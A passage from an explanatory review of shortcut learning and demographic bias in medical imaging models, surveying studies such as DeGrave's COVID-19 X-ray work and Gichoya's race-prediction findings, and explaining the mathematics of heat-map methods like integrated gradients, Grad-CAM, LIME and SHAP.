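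The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network relied on drains, because untreated cases might simply be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In the two chest X-ray datasets it examines, models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, even when the patient had no pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen's experiment with drains also suggests that models rely on them. Good average accuracy can still hide such failures in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text perform very poorly on particular findings.

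Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink in a photograph can predict cancer. Winkler and colleagues (2019) studied whether this affected a skin cancer classifier that had European approval. According to DeGrave, they compared the classifier's outputs before and after someone applied the ink to the patient's skin, and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. Because the lesion itself was the same, this is about as direct as a test of reliance can be. The test doesn't require a heat map, but researchers have to suspect the ink before they can run it.

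### COVID-19 and the joined datasets

In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Images from COVID-19 patients were scarce, so several groups took them from one source and the COVID-negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the two sources then predicted the disease almost perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their Dataset I combined a public online collection of COVID-19 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with ChestX-ray14. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer case, with both sources from the Valencia region of Spain. A later version of the study, a chapter of DeGrave's dissertation, added a third dataset with positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same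 period. They tested the models trained on Dataset I on Dataset II, and the other models on Dataset I.

| Training data | Positive images | Negative images | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | Online collection | One US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | Several hospitals around Valencia | One hospital in Valencia, at another time | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Dataset III | Same as Dataset II | Same hospitals and period as the positive images | 0.79 | 0.80 |

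The models trained on Dataset I lost about half of their advantage over guessing when tested on images from a different source. The researchers tried nine other kinds of network, including three that other groups had designed for COVID-19, and all of them did much worse on external images. They also considered whether "positive" meant something different in the two datasets, since published figures tend to show obvious disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap in performance remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

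The fall in AUC suggested shortcuts but did not identify them. To look for them, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a heat-map method that scores each pixel by how much it contributes to the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a set of reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and arrows and other annotations on images from journals. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region.

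The researchers then used a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to convert one kind of image into another. One network learned to edit negative X-rays so that a second network could not tell them from positive ones, and another pair learned to convert positive X-rays to negative. An image converted and then converted back had to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The edits made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as expected for a lung infection, but they also changed the side markers and the brightness of the image borders.

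The CycleGAN learned from the images without the COVID-19 classifiers, so its edits show how the sources differ. The researchers then ran the classifiers on the edited images to test whether they used these differences. The classifiers mostly scored the images as the class they had been converted to. Measured against the original labels, their AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 on one dataset and 0.11 on the other. The edits therefore included most of what the classifiers relied on. But each image had changed in several ways at once, so the test could not separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers or borders.

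The researchers also tested what influenced the model by cutting and pasting parts of X-rays. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's score for the negative one rose from about one in a million to just under 50%, and the score for the positive one fell from 99.995% to 98.8%. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had less effect. The marker had a large influence, but neither classification would have changed at a threshold of 0.5, so other features also mattered. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the score from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. DeGrave reports similar effects in random samples of 20 X-rays for each experiment.

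The heat map for that negative X-ray highlighted the shoulders only after the researchers moved them. Before that, the model may have been using the empty corners as evidence against COVID-19, which is hard to see in a heat map.

### Why the markers were easier to see

A side marker is small, has sharp edges and has no medical meaning, so it is as easy to recognise on a heat map as a copyright tag. A researcher can also cut it out and paste it into another image to check its effect. DeGrave and colleagues could even see the difference in markers between sources without a model, by averaging all the X-rays from each source into a single picture.

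A highlighted diaphragm or image edge is more ambiguous. DeGrave and colleagues attribute these highlights to differences in how patients stood and in the direction of the X-ray beam, but the map shows only the location. They acknowledge that the explanation methods pointed out diffuse traces, such as those of the patient's sex and the beam direction, less clearly. They therefore trained the same kind of network to predict sex and beam direction, and it achieved AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on both internal and external images.

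That result shows that the cues were available, but not that the COVID-19 models relied on them. DeGrave and colleagues think the models probably did, because both cues correlated with the disease in the training data. If so, the external test would have missed some of this reliance. In both datasets a larger share of the COVID-19 patients were men, so a model that used sex to predict the disease would still have benefited from doing so at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the cues that might have carried over to the new hospitals and did not measure it.

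Image sharpness and contrast are also spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each trained to detect one shortcut. The networks detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

DeGrave retrained the models on X-rays cropped to the central 75%, which cut off the side markers, but their external AUC did not improve. The models probably turned to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs relative to the picture. A heat map can thus correctly identify one shortcut without showing how many others there are.

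Better data helped more. Models trained on Dataset III had an external AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for those trained on Dataset II, although Dataset III had only about a twentieth as many images. Their internal AUC was 0.79, so internal testing gave a good estimate of their performance on external data. The researchers compared heat maps from the two sets of models for 21 X-rays and judged that 19 showed less dependence on shortcuts with Dataset III. In the other two, the maps showed the Dataset III models giving more weight to a gas bubble in the stomach and to a medical device.

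Several of the groups whose approach DeGrave and colleagues reproduced had published their own heat maps without reporting any shortcuts. Each group showed maps for one to three X-rays, mostly made with a method called Grad-CAM. The developers of COVID-Net, a network designed for this task, used a different method and showed three. When DeGrave and colleagues trained the same network on similar data, its AUC fell sharply on external images, so the original probably had shortcuts too. It is unclear whether the earlier groups missed them because they looked at so few images or because their methods did not reveal them.

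A system's design can also make its heat maps look reassuring. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and a second to make the diagnosis. The heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed bias from the choice of database. If the second network received little of the image outside the lungs, its maps could hardly have highlighted anything else.

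A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Knee X-rays and refried beans

Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, a task with no sensible medical basis. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, the predictions about beans were moderately accurate and came with spurious heat maps.

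Eating beans is unlikely to change how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the network probably used something that correlates with diet, such as the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, or the hospital that took the X-ray. A heat map method that scores regions will give some region the highest score, whatever the prediction. If the label had been early arthritis, readers could have taken a highlighted joint as confirmation that the network had found the disease.

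### Device signatures in photoacoustic images

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images from two devices of the same model can be pooled safely. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound, revealing blood and oxygen levels. The study used calf images of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the leg, and 142 healthy volunteers.

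Each device had its own pattern of noise and faulty sensors. The researchers corrected the images for these, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was 0.98 even on patches of 3 × 3 millimetres, so very small parts of the image contained traces of the device. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77, so a network trained on these images could learn to recognise the device more easily than the disease.

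The researchers controlled how strongly device and disease correlated by choosing which patients to include. They measured the correlation with a coefficient, φ, which is 0 when device and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. If half the patients are ill and each device supplies half the images, a φ of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one device are ill and 25% on the other.

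Models trained at this level did well on test images with the same correlation and worse as it weakened or reversed. Their specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the devices, because they tended to label patients on one device as ill and patients on the other as healthy. Models trained on balanced data showed no significant difference. Some bias was evident even at a φ of 0.25, which in the same example means disease rates of 62.5% and 37.5%. Multi-hospital studies could easily have imbalances of that size. The two devices were different versions of the same device model, so two identical machines might differ less.

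Bender and colleagues also averaged Grad-CAM maps over a balanced test set. Without a shortcut in the training data, the maps highlighted the central tissue, where signs of the disease should be. As the correlation between device and disease increased, the highlighted area moved towards deep, noisy tissue and the space above the skin. When the correlation was perfect, the maps showed an arc that resembled one device's noise pattern.

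The heat maps revealed the shortcut here, but under favourable conditions. The researchers already knew what the noise looked like and could compare each biased model with one that had no shortcut. A developer with only the biased model cannot make that comparison. The maps were also most obviously wrong when the correlation was strongest. At weaker, more realistic correlations, much of the shift was towards deep tissue, and someone who did not know about the noise there might have seen nothing odd.

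### What published cases leave out

Each of these investigations started from uneven disease rates, a drop in performance at another hospital, a pattern in the errors or a cue the researchers already suspected, rather than from a heat map. Heat maps were most useful in the COVID-19 study, where the researchers used them to pick out specific cues to test by editing the images.

These cases show that some medical imaging models rely on shortcuts, and the best of them show how the cue affects the score. They provide little evidence of how common this is, because researchers tend to investigate models and datasets that look suspicious, and a search that finds nothing is less likely to be published. The Adelaide hip-fracture model is a rare published example of a model that passed such an investigation.

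Because of the same selection, these cases can't be used to calculate how often heat maps miss a shortcut. If a team sees highlighted lungs in a few maps and stops checking, the shortcut stays unknown unless someone else investigates, as others did with COVID-19 models. Measuring the miss rate requires models whose shortcuts are known in advance, so some researchers plant artificial tags in the training images.

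## Measurements of demographic traces and unequal errors

A tag that researchers plant in an image is easy to recognise on a heat map. A patient's race, sex and age also leave traces in medical images, but radiologists cannot see some of them. One group of studies measures how well a network can predict these attributes from an image. Another compares how often diagnostic models miss disease in different groups of patients. Separate evidence is needed to show that models make unequal errors because they recognise race or sex, although the two groups of studies together suggest it.

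### Predicting race from images

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. Most radiologists believed that nobody could identify a patient's race from a medical image. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black from White patients.

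| Image | AUC on the same source | AUC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

The researchers then tested whether simpler factors could explain how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65. The networks did about as well on X-rays without any disease as on the full set. They also did well after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove most of the information about bone density.

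Filtering the images did not isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter blurs an image, keeping broad shapes and discarding fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks' performance fell only when the blurring was severe. After strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray, but networks still predicted race well. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and the networks beat chance even at 4 × 4 pixels.

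For the cropping tests, the researchers divided each X-ray into nine rectangles. Removing any one of them made little difference to how well networks predicted race. In most cases, networks could predict race almost as well from a single rectangle as from the whole image, although some parts contained little information about it. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, but less well than from the complete X-ray.

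Gichoya and colleagues made heat maps for seven of their datasets. When they covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. Those regions therefore probably mattered, although covering part of an image can also lower performance by making the image unfamiliar to the network. The maps did not help to explain the predictions. No region stood out consistently, and the team describes them as "non-contributory".

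The way hospital staff take and process an image might also reveal race, but networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site could still predict it. The researchers also assumed that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients had their X-rays taken in the same way whatever their race. This was probably too optimistic, since Lotter (2024) found that part of the race signal comes from acquisition settings. Some of the signal that seems to come from patients' bodies may therefore come from differences in their care, for instance if one group more often needs a portable machine. Howard and colleagues had similarly found that a hospital's staining of tissue slides helped a network infer ethnicity.

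These experiments show that race is easy for a network to learn. Gichoya and colleagues also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that lead to different health outcomes. Their experiments did not test this claim, which they based on earlier reports of unequal errors, especially in chest X-ray models.

### Which patients the models miss

The best-known of these reports is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on a set of 707,626 images from all three. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The networks received the images but no other information about the patients.

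The study concentrates on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. For each group of patients, the underdiagnosis rate is

P(model predicts "no finding" | group, disease recorded).

The researchers measured the share of sick patients whom the model called healthy because hospitals might use such a model for triage, where a sick patient it cleared would wait longer for a doctor. They used one decision threshold for all patients.

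In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset for which the researchers had race and insurance data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, for example, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The researchers could compare age and sex groups across all the datasets.

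| Dataset | Sex with the higher rate | Age group with the highest rate | Highest age group among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Female | Under 20 | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Female | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Male | Over 80 | Under 20 |
| All three combined | Female | Under 20 | Under 20 |

ChestX-ray14 is the exception, possibly because it has very few patients over 80. It also comes from a research hospital that admits only people with an illness it is studying.

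Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease usually had fewer false alarms. A model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more of both errors, so the models' scores for these patients leaned towards "healthy". Some of the rankings reversed when the measure was the share of patients called healthy who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer of the younger patients were ill to begin with.

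### The dispute over the cause

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show whether the models or the data had produced the gaps, but they did not claim that the models were fair.

They objected partly because they expected differences in case mix to produce unequal error rates under a single threshold. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40.

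Different disease rates alone would not change the underdiagnosis rate of a model that ignored age, because the rate is calculated only among sick patients. But a network that recognises younger patients can start from a lower probability of disease for them, as the network in the two-hospital example did for patients at B, so their disease has to look more obvious to cross the threshold. The type of disease can also affect the underdiagnosis rate. Patients whom the models wrongly called healthy were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion, and less likely to have fluid around the lung. A group with many lesions and little fluid could therefore have a high underdiagnosis rate even if the model treated every group alike.

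The other part of the objection concerns label bias, which can make the test miss bias in a model or find it in a fair one. A model that repeats doctors' errors looks accurate on labels with the same errors, as Petersen and colleagues pointed out. But in the earlier example, where doctors missed 80 of 200 sick women, a model that correctly flagged all 200 would seem to raise 80 false alarms.

Bernhardt and colleagues point out that interpreting the gaps as underdiagnosis by the model requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct for every group. But the training and test images came from a random split of the same collections, so the training labels would also be largely correct, and the model could not have learned to underdiagnose from them. The labels were also noisy. When the developers of CheXpert compared their labelling software with radiologists, its F1 score for "no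 finding" was only 0.76.

A second published comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), argued the point stated in its title. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the points in their reply, including those about differing disease rates, biased training data and the labelling software. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases which developers must address before using such models on patients.

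The reply is reasonable but limited. A sick patient whom a model clears may be harmed whatever caused the error, so the gaps are a good reason not to use these models for triage. They are much weaker evidence that the models relied on race or sex.

### Why encoding does not prove reliance

Gichoya and colleagues had also found that they could predict race from the internal values of a network trained only to detect disease. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined what such a result can show. The test trains a new final layer on a frozen network, as Drenkow and colleagues did to predict the year of collection. The new layer learns its own weights, which may be unrelated to those the network uses for diagnosis.

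Suppose a network reduces each image to two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. The disease score might depend on x₁ + x₂, while race shows up in x₁ − x₂. Both use the same two numbers, but the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. A new layer trained on x₁ and x₂ could therefore predict race perfectly even though the diagnosis did not use it. Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because failing to predict race would rule out its use in the diagnosis, but predicting it would not confirm that use.

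They also measured how much of the racial gap in errors came from the make-up of the test set. In both datasets, Black patients were younger on average than White patients and had different rates of disease. The researchers drew new test sets from the original ones, balancing the racial groups and controlling for age and disease rates. They used the same networks, with a threshold that gave a 20% false-positive rate over all patients.

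| Error | Dataset | Original test set (White / Black) | Resampled test set (White / Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy | MIMIC-CXR | 19% / 25% | 20% / 21% |
| Sick patients called healthy | CheXpert | 20% / 23% | 20% / 20% |
| Missed fluid around the lung | MIMIC-CXR | 16% / 21% | 15% / 20% |
| Missed fluid around the lung | CheXpert | 23% / 29% | 22% / 28% |

Most of the gap in underdiagnosis disappeared, which supports the objection about case mix. The gap in missed fluid hardly changed, so case mix, at least as the researchers measured it, does not explain everything. The resampled sets also kept the original labels, so this test would not have revealed whether doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients.

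Networks trained on one dataset and tested on the other had similar gaps. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients and not from what the models learned. That is plausible, but both datasets come from US hospitals and the same kind of software labelled both, so networks could have learned similar biases from each.

### Encoding and unequal errors across thousands of models

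A single model cannot show whether encoding and unequal errors are correlated, so *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposed measuring both across a set of models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. The models covered four diagnostic labels, four patient attributes and six training methods, each with a range of settings.

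To measure how strongly a model encoded an attribute, the researchers trained a new final layer to predict the attribute and recorded its AUC. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups' rates of missed disease, which reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, was 0.82 for age in predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in predicting fluid around the lung, and 0.59 for sex in predicting pneumothorax.

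This is better evidence of reliance than encoding alone, but it is still a correlation. Some training settings might increase both encoding and unequal errors without one causing the other. Age is especially hard to assess because many signs of disease are also signs of ageing. Attempts to correct the models add some evidence of reliance. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial training, which penalises a model for encoding the patient's group, could close the gap with little loss in AUC. A method that gives more weight to the worst-off group could also do this, so a smaller gap does not by itself identify the cause.

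For "no finding", models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, so a score of 0.6 corresponded to different risks in different groups. This reflects a mathematical constraint as much as a failure of the correction methods. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot in general have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups and also be calibrated for each group.

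The corrected models also did not reliably stay fair at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much weaker predictor of fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

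The researchers explain this by splitting the new gap into two parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

Correcting a model at its original hospital reduces only the part of the error gap that was already present there. One model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had a gap of about 0.1 percentage points between women and men on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The new hospital may have different disease rates, equipment or patients, and the original correction doesn't ensure that these differences affect both groups equally.

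Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute led, on average, to smaller gaps in error rates between groups on external data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on internal data. Measuring encoding can therefore help a developer who has no data from the new hospital choose a model, even if high encoding proves little about whether a model's errors are unequal. The evidence is weaker for race than for age or sex because CheXpert was the only external dataset that recorded race.

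### Distorting the images to hide the cues

If models rely on demographic traces, making the traces harder to detect should make the models' errors more equal. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Drop the shortcuts* by randomly rotating, slanting, shrinking and warping chest X-rays. The method does not need demographic labels.

When the researchers trained and tested networks on distorted images, the AUC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, and the AUC for Asian patients fell from 0.937 to 0.712. The AUCs for the age groups also fell. The AUC for sex fell only slightly, from 0.992 to 0.986.

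They then trained networks on distorted images to detect ten findings. The average gap in error rates fell from 0.055 to 0.052 between racial groups, from 0.208 to 0.179 between age groups, and from 0.027 to 0.021 between the sexes. The paper reports these changes as reductions of 5%, 14% and 22%. The absolute change for race is tiny, and the margins of error are far wider than any of these changes.

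The result for sex also fits poorly with the proposed explanation, because the relative reduction was largest for sex, which the distortions had barely hidden. Distortion may have made the networks' errors a little more equal for some other reason, such as better general training. The effects were larger in brain scans, where the AUC for sex fell from 0.856 to 0.555 and the gap in errors between the sexes fell from 0.258 to 0.178, but that dataset had only 272 patients.

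### Foundation and vision-language models

Demographic traces in a foundation model could affect many diagnostic tools, since developers build them on the same pretrained network. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared a foundation model with a network trained directly on CheXpert and found that the foundation model's internal values differed more between men and women and between racial groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a foundation model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from each subgroup. A simple classifier built on the model's internal values predicted sex, age and race better than the radiologists did.

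The most detailed attempt to separate encoding from reliance in these models is by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and kept the foundation models frozen, training only a simple classifier on the models' internal values. For each of 24 patient attributes, they estimated how the internal values varied with the attribute and subtracted that part:

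X̃ = X − X̂(a).

Here X is the set of internal values and X̂(a) is the part of X that a linear formula predicts from attribute a. They then retrained the classifier on X̃ and measured how far its AUC fell.

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

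Of the three attributes, the models encoded sex most strongly, but their diagnoses hardly depended on it. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the size of the fall, as expected from the two-hospital example.

Kim and colleagues also compared diagnostic AUC between four racial groups. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC averaged 0.071 across six models, and removing race reduced it only to 0.070. Removing two heart conditions along with race widened it to 0.079. This suggests that the gap did not come from a simple use of race. Some of it may be chance variation in the smaller groups, because the groups' AUCs differed little when averaged over models and findings, all lying between 0.752 and 0.767.

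This finding may not contradict that of Yang and colleagues, who got fairer models by reducing encoding, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues removed only linear traces, and a small neural network could still predict sex and race from what remained, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. They also retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could make up for the loss with correlated information. And overall AUC can stay nearly the same when one group's scores shift and more of its patients fall below the threshold. At a fixed threshold, specificity differed by 14 to 17 points between age groups and between racial groups. The study is strong evidence against inferring that a model relies on demographic information because it encodes it, but it does not rule out that the models relied on race. It also leaves open what happens when developers retrain the whole foundation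 model for a diagnosis, as they often do.

General-purpose models can be told a patient's race in the prompt, which makes it easier to test whether they rely on it. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. It found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy with basic prompts, and none when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten, but an even spread across four racial groups would give two or three, so this is weak evidence that they fared worst. The study tested the effect of stating a patient's race, not the effect of traces that a network might find in the image.

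### What a heat map would have to show

Radiologists could recognise the side marker in the COVID-19 images, and researchers could paste it into another X-ray to test its effect. Nobody can do the same with race, because nobody knows what the cue looks like. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, published in August 2026, still describes the way networks recover race as unexplained.

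A heat map is meant to show where in an image a model found the information it used, and for race that may be almost everywhere. If most ninths of an X-ray are each enough to identify a patient's race, a map that accurately coloured the whole image would give a reader nothing specific to investigate. A map that highlighted one region might show only one of many places that contain the same information. Zech and colleagues' maps for identifying the hospital had the same problem, but readers of those maps could look for the metal token, and no equivalent is known for race.

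The trace can also lie in the same place as the disease. Suppose a model has learned that younger patients are less often ill, so it gives the same haze in the lung a lower score in a younger patient. A map that highlighted the haze would be correct, and a radiologist would find it reassuring, but it would not show that the patient's age had changed the score. To detect the effect of age, someone would have to compare patients with similar disease and different ages, or change the apparent age in the image without changing the disease.

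Wang and colleagues' heat maps show how hard such maps are to interpret. In one example, the original network's maps for a finding, race, age and sex all looked similar. The network might have used demographic traces for diagnosis, or all four tasks might simply have drawn on the same part of the chest. The average maps changed after training on distorted images, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had previously used demographic features as shortcuts. But they also call such maps "notoriously unreliable" and acknowledge that the maps could not show how models exploit demographic features. To avoid relying on a reader's eye, Achara and colleagues compare maps statistically over many images, but this still requires maps that respond to what the model computes.

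## What heat maps and attention maps compute

Gradient methods produce a heat map by measuring how the model's score responds to changes in the pixels, while masking methods hide parts of the image and compare the scores. Attention maps show weights that a transformer uses while computing its answer. What a map can reveal about a shortcut depends on how the map is defined, even if the software works correctly.

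### Gradients and integrated gradients

An input gradient measures how a small change in each pixel would change the score for one diagnosis, with the model's parameters held fixed:

G_i = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i.

Here x is the image, x_i is the brightness of pixel i, and S(x) is the score for the diagnosis. A gradient of 0.25 means brightening the pixel by a tiny amount raises the score by a quarter of that amount. A model that detects 14 conditions has 14 scores, so it has 14 gradient maps for the same X-ray.

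Gradients can miss an important pixel if the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score with a single input. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline x′, a reference image that is supposed to contain no information and is usually black. The method fades the baseline into the image in small steps and calculates the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change in brightness:

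IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The pixel values add up to the difference between the two scores, S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. A pixel that lowered the score gets a negative value. Expected gradients, the method DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 models, averages the result over many baselines.

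Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. In their example image of a retina, the map highlighted a few spots that seem to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network was using the lesions' boundaries.

### A model that measures exposure

Suppose a model outputs the mean brightness of four pixels:

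S(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 4.

A simple model could output the average of four pixel values. A network could learn something similar if a hospital with many sick patients also overexposed its X-rays. For pixels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the model's output is 0.5. The gradient is 0.25 for every pixel at every step from a black baseline to the image, so integrated gradients gives the pixels 0.225, 0.175, 0.05 and 0.05. These add up to 0.5, as completeness requires.

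The model relies on the exposure of the whole film, but the map is a copy of the image at a quarter of its brightness. If the bright pixels show bone and the dark ones show lung, the map highlights bone, and a radiologist might wrongly conclude that the model relied on the skeleton.

The calculation is correct, since the bright pixels do contribute more to the mean. But a second model that ignores the lung and outputs (x₁ + x₂) / 3.2 also gives a score of 0.5, and its map is about 0.28, 0.22, 0 and 0. The two maps would look much the same on a coloured overlay. Darkening only the lung pixels would distinguish the models, because it would lower only the first model's score.

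Changing the exposure would not make the first map clearer. If every pixel were a fifth darker, the output would fall to 0.4 and every value in the map would fall by a fifth. Software often rescales each map to its own maximum before colouring it, in which case the coloured map would not change.

A heat map shows which parts of an image contributed to a model's score, but not which properties of those parts the model used. Location is almost enough to show that the model relied on a side marker, but not that it relied on the film's exposure.

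### Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the standard type of image network before transformers. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse, often 7 × 7 cells. It calculates the gradient of the diagnosis score for every cell and averages these gradients over each feature map to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps:

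w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S / ∂A^k_ij,

map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k).

A^k is feature map number k, A^k_ij is the cell in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, the software stretches the small grid over the image, which makes Grad-CAM heat maps look blurry.

Because of the ReLU, a Grad-CAM map omits regions that count against the diagnosis, such as the empty corners that may have lowered the COVID-19 score in DeGrave and colleagues' study.

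LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes the steps. LIME divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels called superpixels, makes many copies with some of them hidden, and records the score for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores by choosing the weights w that minimise

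Σ_z π(z) × [S(z) − w₀ − Σ_i w_i z_i]².

Each z describes one copy, with z_i equal to 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. S(z) is the model's score for that copy, w₀ is a constant, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight w_i determines the colour of superpixel i. Most versions also include a penalty that keeps the weights small.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The players here are the features of the image, which can be pixels or larger patches. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for feature j:

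Φ_j = Σ_J [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] × [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)].

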